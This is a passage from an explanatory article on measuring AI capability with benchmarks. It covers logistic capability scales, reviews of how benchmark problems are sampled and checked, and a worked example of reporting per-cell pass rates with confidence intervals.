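The same mathematics can join whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on one scale. For example, if α = 1 for two benchmarks and a model scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one, its capability is 1 unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 2 units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new benchmark should then score 88% on the old one, even if nobody tests it there. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses this approach, so progress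 can still be tracked after individual benchmarks saturate.

A single scale hides uneven skills. Ho and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified fitted their formula badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on it than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. A company choosing a coding model by the overall figure would underestimate the first and overestimate the second. The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the overall figure. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the problems and answers would be the same.

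The two-parameter model also implicitly weights the problems within a benchmark. Each solved problem raises the ability estimate in proportion to its discrimination, regardless of how common that kind of problem is in the target population. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same pass rate can therefore receive different ability estimates. Suppose several otherwise weak models are good at geometry. Their successes make geometry problems look like poor discriminators, so the formula gives those problems less weight. A designer who drops poor discriminators would then remove the evidence that these models are good at geometry.

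Statisticians can instead estimate several abilities for each model, such as one for graphs and one for dynamic programming. Results from DevBench suggest that this would be useful for code, since Kumarappan and colleagues needed two or three dimensions to account for most of the variation across its six categories. But estimating more abilities requires more data, and Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they tried statistical models with several abilities. The ability scale is therefore best used alongside the cell results, mainly to track progress over time.

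### What designers do in practice

Two large reviews suggest that few benchmarks follow a procedure like this one. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The table shows how the benchmarks' designers chose their problems, and many used more than one method.

| Sampling method | Used at least partly | Used exclusively |
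|---|---|---|
| Targeted (choose problems to cover a defined area) | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion (keep everything that meets set rules) | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience (take what is readily available) | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random (draw from a defined area) | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Convenience sampling can also bias a problem set in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

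Only 5.7% of those benchmarks, about 25, were about writing code. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews code benchmarks specifically. It covers 672 of them from 2014 to 2025, up from 274 in its first version, *How Should We Build a Benchmark?* It found that 46.0% reported no quality check, 67.1% didn't remove duplicates and 79.8% did nothing about contamination. Two thirds of the evaluations ran each model only once. In a closer look at 30 prominent or recent benchmarks, 20% didn't state which capabilities they tested, so a reader can't judge whether their mix of problems is right.

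These figures may overstate the faults somewhat, because Cao and colleagues counted a step as missing if a benchmark's paper didn't mention it. In a sign of improvement, the number of new benchmarks with manual checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025. But more than 15% of the 49 researchers the team surveyed didn't know that the choice of problems should reflect the benchmark's intended scope.

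### How to report the results

A report should give the number of problems, the pass rate and an interval for each cell, then a total weighted for the target population. Suppose the delivery company's benchmark has 96 problems in five of its six cells, but the designer found no suitable hard dynamic programming problems.

| Cell | Share of target | Solved | Pass rate (95% Wilson interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
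| Graph search, easy | 30% | 86 of 96 | 90% (82% to 94%) |
| Graph search, hard | 20% | 38 of 96 | 40% (30% to 50%) |
| Data structures, easy | 25% | 90 of 96 | 94% (87% to 97%) |
| Data structures, hard | 5% | 52 of 96 | 54% (44% to 64%) |
| Dynamic programming, easy | 10% | 77 of 96 | 80% (71% to 87%) |
| Dynamic programming, hard | 10% | not tested | unknown |

The model solved 71.5% of the 480 problems, but that figure gives every tested cell equal weight. Weighted by their shares of the target population, which add up to 90%, the tested cells give a pass rate of 76.6%. The standard error is

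standard error = √( Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ ) / Σ wᵢ

which is 1.75 points here, for a margin of 3.4.

The more cells a report gives intervals for, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses the true value. With 21 independent 95% intervals, that chance is 66%. To keep it to about 5%, the designer can replace the multiplier 1.96 with 3.04, which widens the margin for 96 problems from 10 points to 15.5. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free program that widens the intervals when comparing multiple models and marks models whose results are too close to rank.

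The designer should also publish each model's result on every problem, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends. Readers can then apply their own weights, compare models problem by problem and look for faulty tasks.

The report should make no claim about an empty cell. A hierarchical model could estimate the pass rate for hard dynamic programming, but the estimate would rest entirely on the assumption that this cell follows the same pattern as the others. Without that assumption, the designer can say only that the pass rate on the company's whole target population is between 69% and 79%, before allowing for sampling error.
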